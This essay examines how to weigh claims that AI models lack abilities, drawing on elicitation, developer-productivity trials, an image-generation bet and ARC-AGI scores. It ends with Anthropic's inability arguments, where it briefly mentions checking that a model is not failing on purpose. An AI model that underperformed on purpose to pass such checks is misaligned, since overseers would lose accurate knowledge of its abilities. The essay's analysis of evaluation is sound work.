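One genuine success can show that a model is able to do a task. A claim that it cannot do the task covers every prompt, tool and amount of computing time that people might reasonably try, and perhaps further training too. That claim usually rests on the model having failed when someone asked in a particular way.

The same model can fail or pass the same question depending on how much computation it does before answering. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that lets the user choose how many times it repeats its internal calculations. It had to complete a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". A tester who allowed only a few repetitions would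 have reported a failure of common sense. Reasoning models also do better on hard mathematics and science questions when they can use more computation to work through them.

Repeating the same attempt helps only a little. If a model succeeds 14% of the time with a certain prompt, it will still fail 20 times in a row in about one case out of 20. So 20 failures rule out a high success rate with that prompt and leave other prompts untested. A fair attempt by the researcher would include at least the following:

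- giving the model the background, instructions and examples that her students receive;
- trying several prompts, including some written by a person who expects the model to succeed;
- providing the usual tools and enough time, and increasing both until the results stop improving;
- letting the model revise its work after the sort of criticism a student would get;
- using the same procedure on a task that the model is known to do well, to check that the procedure itself isn't the obstacle.

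She also has to avoid supplying the ability herself. If her prompt warns the model about the four dead ends that her students recognised, a good choice shows only that it can follow advice. Further training raises the same problem, because it may bring out an ability the model already had or teach it a new one. A model that improves after ten examples probably had most of what it needed. If it needs thousands of examples of good and bad projects, the researcher could fairly say that the original model lacked the ability and gained it through retraining.

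No one can try every way of getting a model to do something, so saying that it "cannot" is nearly always too strong. The researcher can instead say that the model shows poor judgement with the tools and time it was given and with prompts from people who tried hard to get good work from it. That is enough if she would use the model under those conditions, but it would not be enough for a safety officer who has to consider what a determined stranger might get the model to do.

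### How far this should change a reader's mind

High scores are fairly strong evidence that a model has an untested ability similar to the tested ones, such as solving a new kind of short logic problem. Someone who claims otherwise should be able to show the model failing. The studies of correlation and prediction should only slightly lower a reader's estimate of a gap in research judgement, because their tasks were short and had answers that someone could mark.

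METR's two studies, by contrast, confirm that a widespread complaint from users was about a real problem that the scores didn't show. This makes similar complaints more believable, particularly about work that experts judge by reading it. But the studies don't confirm any of those other complaints, and a reader who already doubted that models lack research judgement could reasonably still doubt it.

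The researcher's own evidence could count for more than any of these studies. If she asked the model only once, without giving it access to the notebooks, its four dead ends should barely affect her colleague's opinion. If she made the kind of attempt described above, and supervisors also rated the model's choices as poor without knowing whether a model or a student had made each one, the model's exam results would not be enough to answer her.

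## How far experience with models counts as evidence

A researcher may be unable to explain how she knows that a model lacks judgement, but that alone is no reason to dismiss her claim. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Someone can pick a friend's face out of a crowd, for example, but may not be able to describe it well enough for a stranger to find it. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit, and much professional skill depends on it. A supervisor who has watched forty doctoral projects may recognise a hopeless one from its first page, before she can list its faults.

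Regular users also see work that tests leave out. Few benchmarks follow one piece of work for weeks, but someone who uses a model every day finds out how it handles a change of plan or its own mistake from the day before. If gaps are most common where measurement is hard, as TsviBT argues, these users are the most likely to notice them. But they may also mistake a prejudice for tacit knowledge, since the two can feel the same.

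### Three users' reports

In his 2025 dialogue with Tsvi, Abram Demski described using a language model as an interactive textbook on category theory. He checked all of its explanations and found no flaws, but it made basic mistakes when he asked it to apply the same ideas in a slightly new way. He also asked models to prove new theorems. The proofs looked plausible but typically contained a step that assumed the conclusion. In his experience, newer versions made the same kind of error, but it was harder to spot.

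Demski doesn't name the models or give the questions in his account of these trials, so readers can't ask a newer model the same questions. He hadn't repeated the category theory trial with a reasoning model and thought one might do much better, although he had seen reasoning models produce the faulty proofs. He was also unsure whether the mistakes came from a habit of answering too quickly, which training might fix, or from a deeper inability to go beyond familiar examples.

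In *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, Kaj Sotala (2025) gave enough detail for others to repeat some of his trials. One used a three-by-three grid with six named tiles and three empty squares, and asked for the fewest moves that would turn one arrangement into another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 all failed. Tiles vanished and reappeared in Claude's solution, and the other four models each moved a tile diagonally, which the rules forbid. GPT-4.5's answer gave 30 moves as the minimum, but an online solver needed only 15.

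Sotala gave other examples from everyday use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't consistently follow an instruction to ask one question at a time. In a story he was writing with Claude, a character left her jacket in a closet with an object in the pocket, and later touched the object as if she were still wearing the jacket. He also quoted a user who had repeatedly beaten o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, at tic-tac-toe with the same strategy.

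Readers soon tried the puzzles on other models. Both o1 and its successor o3 solved the tile puzzle by writing and running a search program. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right kind of search but gave the wrong answer, 23 moves. A later reader found that GPT-5 still lost at tic-tac-toe in the usual way, while its "thinking" version blocked the trap.

Since o1 is older than the models Sotala tested, its success with the tiles suggests that elicitation caused much of their trouble. Sotala had seen signs of this. When he began by asking Claude how to approach such a puzzle in general, it named a suitable method and then wrote code that found the 15-move solution. Another reader tried the puzzle using only written text, as a model without tools would have to, and kept losing track of the tiles before he found the answer.

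Sotala thought none of these successes counted against his main claim. He had written in advance that developers could easily train a model to do every task on his list, and that this would provide "zero evidence" that the model could reach general intelligence. He believed models would go on failing at other simple tasks that nobody had trained them to do. Antony Flew's sceptic would ask what could change Sotala's mind. His answer was larger models that again became better at generalizing as quickly as earlier ones had.

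He was at first about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, but after a discussion with readers he lowered this to 30% at most. He changed his mind because he had thought through how a model could learn to check whether anything it had written was unrealistic or contradicted an earlier passage, not because he had seen a new result. His list of failures stayed the same, but he now drew a much weaker conclusion from it.

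In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) described asking language models to tidy up automatic transcripts, choose clips to post and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which are short and consist entirely of language. He was more bothered that they didn't improve with practice. A human assistant learns from corrections, but the user of a model can only keep rewriting its instructions. Patel was describing the models of early 2025 in general, and because his ratings were personal impressions, nobody else can give a newer model a comparable rating.

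In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel predicted that developers would probably release what they would call continual learning in 2026, with models that keep learning while people use them. He expected this to be real progress, but thought models might take another five to ten years to learn as well as a person does. Researchers have since begun to test learning on the job directly.

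Miessler replied in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that the limits Patel described exist only for people who don't make full use of the technology, and that a hundred hours of tinkering was too little. This would be a good objection to the tile puzzle. It is weaker against Patel, because if users need hundreds of hours to find instructions that replace a few corrections to an assistant, the model still differs from the assistant in the way Patel described.

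### When intuition deserves trust

Demski, Sotala and Patel each reported particular failures and offered a diagnosis. Research on expert intuition gives a reason to trust the reports more than the diagnoses. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman was known for documenting the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein for studying experts who decide well without deliberating. In their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, they agreed on two conditions for trusting intuitive judgements. The environment must be regular enough that the cues people notice predict what happens, and people must have a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve luck. Poker players lose good hands, but better play wins more often, so they can learn from experience. A person's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition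 holds.

When Demski finds a circular step in a proof, both conditions hold, because mathematics doesn't change and he can check the step at once. His impression that newer models only hide their errors better is less secure, because it covers several different systems and he used each for a limited time.

The researcher's position is harder. Suppose a model chooses a project that takes three years to show whether it was worth doing, and the developer replaces the model every six months. By the time she learns whether the model chose well, the developer will have replaced it about six times. The newer models may not share the habits she learned to expect, so she may never gain enough experience to predict a model's choices by intuition.

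But she can judge a proposal without predicting the model. She has watched students' projects succeed and fail for decades, and what makes a project hopeless changes much more slowly than the models do. Her colleague should therefore take her seriously when she says a proposal is hopeless, less seriously when she says this model's next proposal will be as bad, and less still when she says models of this kind lack judgement.

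Feedback also has to be clear. *Current Limitations of LLMs* (2026), one user's list of weaknesses as of July 2026, criticises GPT-5 for winning the video game Pokémon Red by developing one powerful creature and beating every opponent with it. A commenter pointed out that the fastest human players do the same. The list's author replied that the limitation was being unable to play any other way. GPT-5 may have that limitation, but winning with the best available strategy can't show that it does.

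### Developers who thought AI made them faster

A programmer who uses AI learns how long each task took, but not how long the same task would have taken without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial for METR that made this comparison. METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects that the developers had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and completed 246 of these tasks, which took about two hours each. For nearly every task, a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

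Before each toss, the developers estimated how long the task would take with and without AI. On average, they expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they believed the reduction had been 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The developers knew roughly how long it had taken, but in effect believed that it would have taken about 149 minutes without AI. Outside experts predicted even larger reductions, with economists expecting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

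The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their estimates correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. They could do this because they had years of feedback on how long tasks take, but they had almost none on the difference AI made.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that AI was unreliable. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Another was that AI didn't use the developers' tacit knowledge of the project. The evidence for this comes mainly from the developers' own reports, but AI also slowed them more on tasks they knew well, which is consistent with this explanation. Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any single explanation, because the trial was too small to separate the causes.

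Newer tools have probably reversed the result. In August 2025, METR began a second trial, in which 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the original developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

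METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the trial missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers refused to take part, since they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was running, and found it hard to say how long the agent's task had taken.

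METR therefore thinks the real speedup was probably larger than it measured. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimated a speedup of about 20%. It used assumptions that deliberately favoured large speedups, to see how much the missing tasks and developers might matter.

The first trial, in which developers overrated AI, gives only a little reason to put extra trust in people who report that an ability is missing. It counts against the suspicion that experienced professionals routinely underrate AI out of pride. But the developers were wrong about time saved, which they couldn't observe, whereas a complaint about a missing ability usually starts with something the user saw go wrong. The same person could overestimate how much a model helps and also misunderstand why it fails, for instance by blaming its judgement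 when the prompt left out a crucial fact.

The trial shows that skilled people with no reason to mislead anyone can use a tool for many hours and still be wrong about whether it helps or hinders them. This is a reason to be cautious about reports from both enthusiastic and disappointed users, and about surveys that developers such as Anthropic conduct among their own staff.

### Better evidence without a benchmark

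The researcher can guard against such mistakes with little effort by writing down what she expects before the model does the work, as METR's developers did. If she predicts that at least three of its next five choices will be dead ends, and only one is, she can't later remember having expected something milder. Sotala could do this too, even though developers may train models on any failure he publishes. He could specify a way of producing tasks instead of naming particular ones. For example, after a model's release, someone else could write twenty new puzzles that most ten-year-olds can solve, and he could predict how many the model would fail.

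A blind comparison prevents the judge from marking work down because a model produced it. Suppose a supervisor reads ten pairs of proposals, each with one from the model and one from a student, without knowing which is which. If the two sources were equally good, she would prefer the student's proposal nine or more times in about 1% of trials (11/1,024). She would prefer it seven or more times in about 17%, so seven out of ten would be weak evidence that the student's proposals are better.

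Complete transcripts let other people look for another explanation for a failure, such as a prompt that hinted at the wrong answer. The researcher should keep the successes as well as the failures. If 1,000 people each give a model 100 easy tasks and it fails 1% of them, it will fail about 1,000 times, and a list of the fifty strangest failures would make it look incapable. A list like Sotala's can show that certain failures happen, but not how often.

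The judge's financial interests also matter. The researcher earns her living partly by choosing projects, so she has some interest in models being bad at it. An employee who owns shares in the developer has the opposite interest. A supervisor from another university who has neither interest would be a better judge.

### Authors who graded agents on their own questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took several of these precautions and examined an ability close to the one the researcher says is missing. They chose two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling a language model's persona by changing its weights, and the other about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate.

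An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the main question of each paper, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credits for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The original papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The reviewers could judge the work in detail because they had spent months on the same questions.

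Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but chose their directions badly. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours. Although it had more than 100 hours left, it never tried a fundamentally different approach and instead wrote a paper arguing that what it had been looking for didn't exist.

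Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that second paper, knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tested don't work, so the agent was right to rule them out. But he called it a "huge leap" to conclude that no other signal would work either. An automatic score for each experiment would have missed this mistake, because the agent ran the experiments competently but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

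Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators wrote down what they expected. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that an agent's paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Ten of them correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. But most also expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix and to report results selectively. Instead, the agents overcame almost every technical obstacle and gave up attractive claims when their experiments didn't support them. Without the written record, the collaborators might easily have believed they had foreseen all of this.

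Kirgis and colleagues gave the question about tables to GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, to check whether the problem lay in one model or its software. GPT-5.6 Sol used up its whole budget in just over two days. It found better data than Opus 4.8 had mostly used, but its experiments were also too small and it contributed nothing new.

The judging was open to bias because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had already answered the questions in their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into superintelligence. Kirgis and colleagues disclose this and have released the reviews, the survey and the logs, apart from detailed material on the paper that is still private. They studied only two questions, and required the agents to write a paper even if their work produced nothing worth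 reporting.

A more serious weakness, for the researcher's purposes, is that no person attempted the same questions within six days. The reviews show that the agents' papers were far below the standard of a good conference, but a competent doctoral student might also have failed in that time. The co-authors also disagree about why the papers were bad. Some see a lack of creativity, others poor reasoning or a tendency to get locked into an early idea. So people can agree that work is bad, and have a complete record of how it was produced, but still disagree about which ability was missing.

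Even so, this is much better evidence of poor research judgement than the reports by Demski, Sotala and Patel, because others can inspect the reviews and repeat the procedure. It applies to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol with general-purpose software, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test stronger models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5. The researcher could improve their design by also giving each question to a doctoral student for the same six days. An editor could then rewrite both papers in one style, and an outside specialist could grade them without knowing which one the model wrote.

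## What became of earlier claims once they were tested

Before anyone runs that comparison, the colleague can point out that people have often said machines lacked some ability, and then someone built a test for it and a machine passed. If this happens nearly every time, he has reason to expect the same of research judgement.

The people who made such claims often reply that the test missed what they meant, and their critics accuse them of changing the claim afterward. One way to decide who is right is to ask whether someone who had read only what the claimant said before the result could have worked out that this result wouldn't settle the matter. If so, the test missed what the claimant meant; otherwise, the claimant has changed the claim. A claimant who passes this check may still have good reason to become less confident.

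### A bet about ravens and llamas

In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but when asked for a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, expected a few months of research to fix most such mistakes in combining the elements of a prompt. A reader called Vitor thought DALL-E 2 made them because it lacked an internal model of the world. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", he wrote, meaning about as hard as building human-level AI. He offered to bet on it and asked for ideas on how to make the claim testable.

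Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of the bet. On 1 June 2025, the best available image model would get five prompts and draw ten images for each. One prompt asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak. Alexander would win $100 if at least three prompts each produced an image that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle disagreements.

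DALL-E 2 got none of the five right. Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander announced that Google's Imagen had got three. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge AI, had his staff judge the pictures. They accepted only one. The bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe, and the red basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim.

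Forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023, but none did. When Chen's team tested DALL-E 3 in January 2024, it got two of the five prompts right. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen still expected a model to win by 2025, but asked how well the bet measured image understanding. On 1 June 2025, GPT-4o got all five prompts right at the first attempt, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

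Vitor, the claimant, had not changed the terms of the bet, and he conceded. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390*, he complained only about Alexander's conduct. Alexander, who had bet on the models, had changed the terms slightly to suit them, then announced, withdrawn and re-announced his victory, all without consulting Vitor. One change let robots stand in for people, because some models refused to draw humans. Alexander apologised.

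The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had no part in the bet but had made a similar claim. In 2022, he wrote in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?* that when he said AI had hit a wall, he meant compositionality more than anything else. After GPT-4o's success, he agreed in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* that Alexander had won but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He argued that the prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. GPT-4o also failed four times in a row to draw a new scene that included a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels.

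Marcus's reply was predictable because he had written to Alexander in June 2022 that the question was whether the general phenomenon recurred, and that particular strings of words didn't matter. By the criterion above, he didn't change his standard.

His claim is still weaker than it was, because the models have made some progress on compositionality. The prompts had been public for a year and a half when DALL-E 3 failed three of them, so publication alone hadn't enabled it to pass. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten tested what he believed was GPT-4o on altered versions of two examples that Marcus had complained about in 2022, stacked coloured blocks and a horse riding a cowboy, and it drew both correctly. It made many errors on one of Marcus's newer prompts, about a woman writing with her left hand while her watch shows 3:20. Marcus himself found GPT-4o markedly better than DALL-E 2.

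Marcus predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. This prediction is too easy to fulfil, because anyone can keep adding details to a prompt until something goes wrong. When Alexander did this, GPT-4o failed to draw a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key. He suspected that the model had trouble keeping track of so many details at once, as a person would after hearing the prompt once. Marcus could make his prediction fairer by setting the number of details now and giving the same prompts to human illustrators.

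### Puzzles that people find easy

The AI researcher François Chollet looks for tasks that ordinary people can do and AI systems can't, and builds benchmarks out of them. ARC-AGI-1, the first in his series, tested whether models could work out a pattern from a few examples. Scores rose from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computation. Chollet responded that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

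By 2025 Chollet was stressing how little it meant to pass ARC-AGI-1. In a post quoted by Willison, he wrote that it was the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, and that failing it signified an almost total inability to adapt. He may always have intended the test this way, but he would need to show that he had described it so before o3 passed it.

ARC-AGI-3's creators were clearer in advance about what scores would mean. The test consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI", said Lukas Donkers, one of its developers, in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*. He added that while it remained unsolved, people could be very confident that AGI had not arrived. In Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, Chollet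 said that any rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring used at the launch in March 2026. The score for each level is the number of actions a person needed divided by the number the AI needed, with the result squared and capped at 100%. If a person needs 10 actions and the AI needs 100, the AI earns 1%. People solved all 135 games, but no leading model reached 1%. The organisers planned to stop a model once it had taken five times as many actions as a person needed. Under that limit a completed level would earn at least 4%, so an average below 1% means the models failed to finish most levels.

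Scores then rose quickly. The third column of the table gives results with the standard harness of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark. A harness is the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and can do. The last column gives results with the developer's own features for managing memory, where there are any. The figures between March and July for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 come from Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

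| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | |
| GPT-5.5 | by July | 0.43% | |
| Opus 4.8 | by July | 1.5% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning setting at "none", compared with 17.5% with the standard harness and the setting at "low".

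Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still a very large improvement in about two months.

A harness can also contain the solution. In tests with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game for which people had designed a harness by hand, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. In July, before Astra's release, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter relies on such settings, so Astra has passed the test on terms Chollet had already accepted. ARC Prize still thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

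ARC Prize also reported a failed prediction of its own. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even when the systems solved a game. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This comparison slightly favors Astra, since the scoring rule at launch used the second-best of ten people instead of the median.

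Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation.

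Donkers had said the same thing before the result, so that isn't goalpost moving. But a test that can only show that AGI is absent leaves Antony Flew's question about what would show that it is present. Marcus partly answers this by saying that at AGI, failures that a teenager would notice will be much harder to find. ARC Prize could say something similar. If people with plenty of time and money can no longer design a task that most people pass and AI systems fail, there is little reason left to think that such a gap exists.

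### Original mathematics

One of TsviBT's criteria was that a system come up with many interesting mathematical concepts on its own. In the same exchange, he said he would be less impressed by success on problems he called highly algebraic, apparently meaning those solvable with existing concepts. He expected AI to do "very impressive things" on such problems. He thought it would be much harder for a system to invent concepts for understanding its material and then use those concepts as material for further inventions. He would be really surprised if a system reinvented most of the definitions mathematicians use. He would learn less from a smaller number, because he couldn't be sure how much conceptual work any single problem required.

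Models have since become very good at problems that other people set. In July 2026, Alberto joked that refuting a conjecture by Paul Erdős, who left hundreds of open problems, was a "piece of cake" for the newest systems. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI has warned that results without such proofs may contain errors.

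A Lean proof is excellent evidence that a theorem is true if someone has checked that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim, but it is not evidence that the concepts in the proof are interesting. Mathematicians would have to adopt the concepts to show that, and it may take years to find out whether they do. TsviBT's criterion also requires the system to work on its own, so readers would need to know how much people had guided the model and selected its results.

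The manuscripts are therefore strong evidence against the claim that AI would never prove new theorems. They don't yet settle TsviBT's claim. If he says that they merely apply existing concepts very well, he will be repeating a distinction he drew in advance. But suppose that in 2029 many mathematicians with no connection to OpenAI are using definitions that first appeared in these manuscripts. If he then says that the definitions only recombine old ideas, he will have changed his standard after seeing the results.

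### Learning on the job

Dwarkesh Patel complained that a model doesn't improve with practice as a human assistant does. ARC-AGI-3 measures something related, because a player who learns a game quickly needs fewer actions. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's announcement of Astra, praised how efficiently the model learns to solve new environments. Astra's notes show part of its method. It invented a compact shorthand for each game and used it to record the rules it had found, the positions of objects and the next steps in its plan.

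The two harnesses separate two kinds of memory that an assistant would need. With the standard harness, the model retains only what it writes in its notes. Astra's score of 62.7% suggests that it often writes down the right things but also loses a lot. With the adapter, it keeps much more of its earlier thinking, and almost all of the difficulty disappears. GPT-5.6 Sol also improved greatly when it could keep its reasoning. Some of the apparent inability to learn was therefore a memory problem, which developers can fix without changing the model.

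These results don't refute Patel's complaint, because he was talking about weeks of work and the games are much shorter. The games also have fixed rules, whereas an editor's preferences are vague and sometimes inconsistent. Neither harness tests whether a model plays better after thirty games.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. An editor could give a model and a new human assistant the same forty transcripts to tidy up, correct each one after they finish it, and let both keep whatever notes they like. Other editors could then rate the first five and last five transcripts without knowing who had edited them. If the model improved as much as the assistant, Patel would have to withdraw his complaint or explain what the test had missed, which would be hard because he complained about exactly this kind of task.

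### A claim that has mostly held up

In a comment on Alexander's post in 2025, Marcus said his main claim in 2022 had been that simply scaling up training data would not solve hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) or reasoning. He thought this still seemed true.

The ARC-AGI-1 scores support him on reasoning. Over four years, larger models raised the score by only five percentage points. The large increase came with o3, which Chollet said had an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". Developers were already training models to reason when Chollet (2025) said in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization".

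Hallucinations persist with the newer methods too. TNW reports that the hallucination rate on a knowledge test by the company Artificial Analysis fell from 92% to 51% with Astra. OpenAI's own test gave Astra a rate of 4.2%, but two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, complained that OpenAI had not disclosed even the number of questions. Neither rate is zero, and they can't both describe how often Astra makes things up in ordinary use.

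Marcus deserves credit for this, but for someone who wants to know what AI can do, his claim about hallucinations has been more useful than his claim about reasoning, because users can still see models hallucinate four years later. On reasoning, he was right about one method, but developers then adopted another, and the models' reasoning improved dramatically within months. Anyone who had relied on that claim to predict what the next systems couldn't do would have been badly wrong.

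Some of Marcus's other claims are harder to judge. In 2014 he challenged developers to build a program that could watch any television programme or video and answer questions about it. In 2025 he said that "of course" nobody had done so, but other readers pointed out that YouTube already had a button for asking Google's Gemini about a video. They gave no figures for Gemini's accuracy, and Marcus didn't say how accurate a program would have to be to meet his challenge.

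### What follows from the record

In the cases with a clear test, the models did lack the ability when the claims were made. DALL-E 2 got no prompts right, and in March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The claimants were wrong about how long the gap would last or what it would take to close it. Vitor thought the problem was as hard as human-level AI, but it took three years. ARC Prize expected people to remain more efficient than AI, but Astra overtook people within six months.

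If people correctly noticed gaps in earlier models and developers later closed them, that history gives the colleague almost no reason to doubt what the researcher says about today's model. He would have reason to doubt her if she also predicted that next year's model will be no better.

People who announced that a gap had closed also have a poor record. Alexander was almost three years early, and the forecasters who put the chance of success in 2023 at 90% were wrong. If the researcher's past errors would count against her, these errors should count against anyone who declares that a model has research judgement after seeing a few good proposals from it.

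The record is also a biased sample because it includes only claims that somebody managed to test. Suppose critics make 100 claims, researchers find tests for 40 of them, and models eventually pass 36 of those tests. Then 90% of the tested claims failed, but nobody knows about the other 60, so the share for all 100 could be anywhere from 36% to 96%. If Jason Wei is right that AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to verify, the untested claims probably fail less often than the tested ones.

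People are also more likely to remember and repeat a confident prediction that a machine later refuted than one that remained true. If half of 40 tested claims had failed, and people remembered three-quarters of the failures but only a quarter of the rest, they would remember 15 failures and 5 successes. A failure rate of 50% would then look like 75%. The few cases here have the same bias, since the image bet and ARC-AGI are well known partly because the scores rose so dramatically. The cases also aren't independent, because Marcus and Chollet appear in several of them and the same few companies built all the models.

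Turing accused his objectors of generalizing too freely from the machines they had seen. The colleague would make a similar mistake if he generalized from the gaps that people had managed to measure to those they hadn't. From the record, we can predict fairly confidently that once someone turns a gap into a short task with a clear score, developers will close most of it within a few years, and perhaps within months. We can predict progress in research judgement much less confidently, because it still has no such test. If the researcher and her colleague built one, he would have good reason to bet that a later model would pass it. Before that happened, she could reasonably ask what a pass would prove about the model's research judgement.

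## How a developer argued that its models lack an ability its tests no longer measure

In February 2026, Anthropic maintained that Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model it sold, could not do a researcher's job. The model had passed most of the tests that Anthropic had built to measure research ability. Anthropic's employees said that the model still lacked "taste", handled vague week-long tasks badly on its own, and struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new.

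### Why Anthropic wanted to rule the ability out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary framework that ties the company's precautions to what its models can do. Anthropic described how it applied the policy to Claude Opus 4.6 in the model's system card, a document about its abilities and risks. One of the policy's thresholds was the ability to do the entire job of a junior researcher who works remotely for Anthropic. The company worried that a model with this ability could speed up AI development so much that Anthropic's methods for assessing and reducing risk would stop working. If a model crossed the threshold, Anthropic had to secure it against theft. It also had to argue in writing that it had identified the main risks from a model with unintended goals and reduced them to an acceptable level.

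For each new model, Anthropic therefore looked for a rule-out, a finding that the model lacks a specified dangerous or consequential ability. Developers use rule-outs in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The part of a safety case that relies on a missing ability is called an inability argument, and it usually goes like this:

1. A model that could do the whole job could also do certain smaller tasks.
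2. This model fails at those tasks.
3. It isn't failing on purpose, and it would still fail if skilled people gave it better prompts and tools.
4. So it can't do the job, and it won't be able to before the developer next checks.

This argument lets a developer rule out an ability without measuring the whole job. A student who can't calibrate an instrument can't run the laboratory, and an examiner can test calibration in an afternoon. But the argument works only while the model fails the smaller tasks. A student who calibrates the instrument perfectly may or may not be able to run the laboratory, so once a model passes those tasks, the results no longer show whether it can do the whole job.

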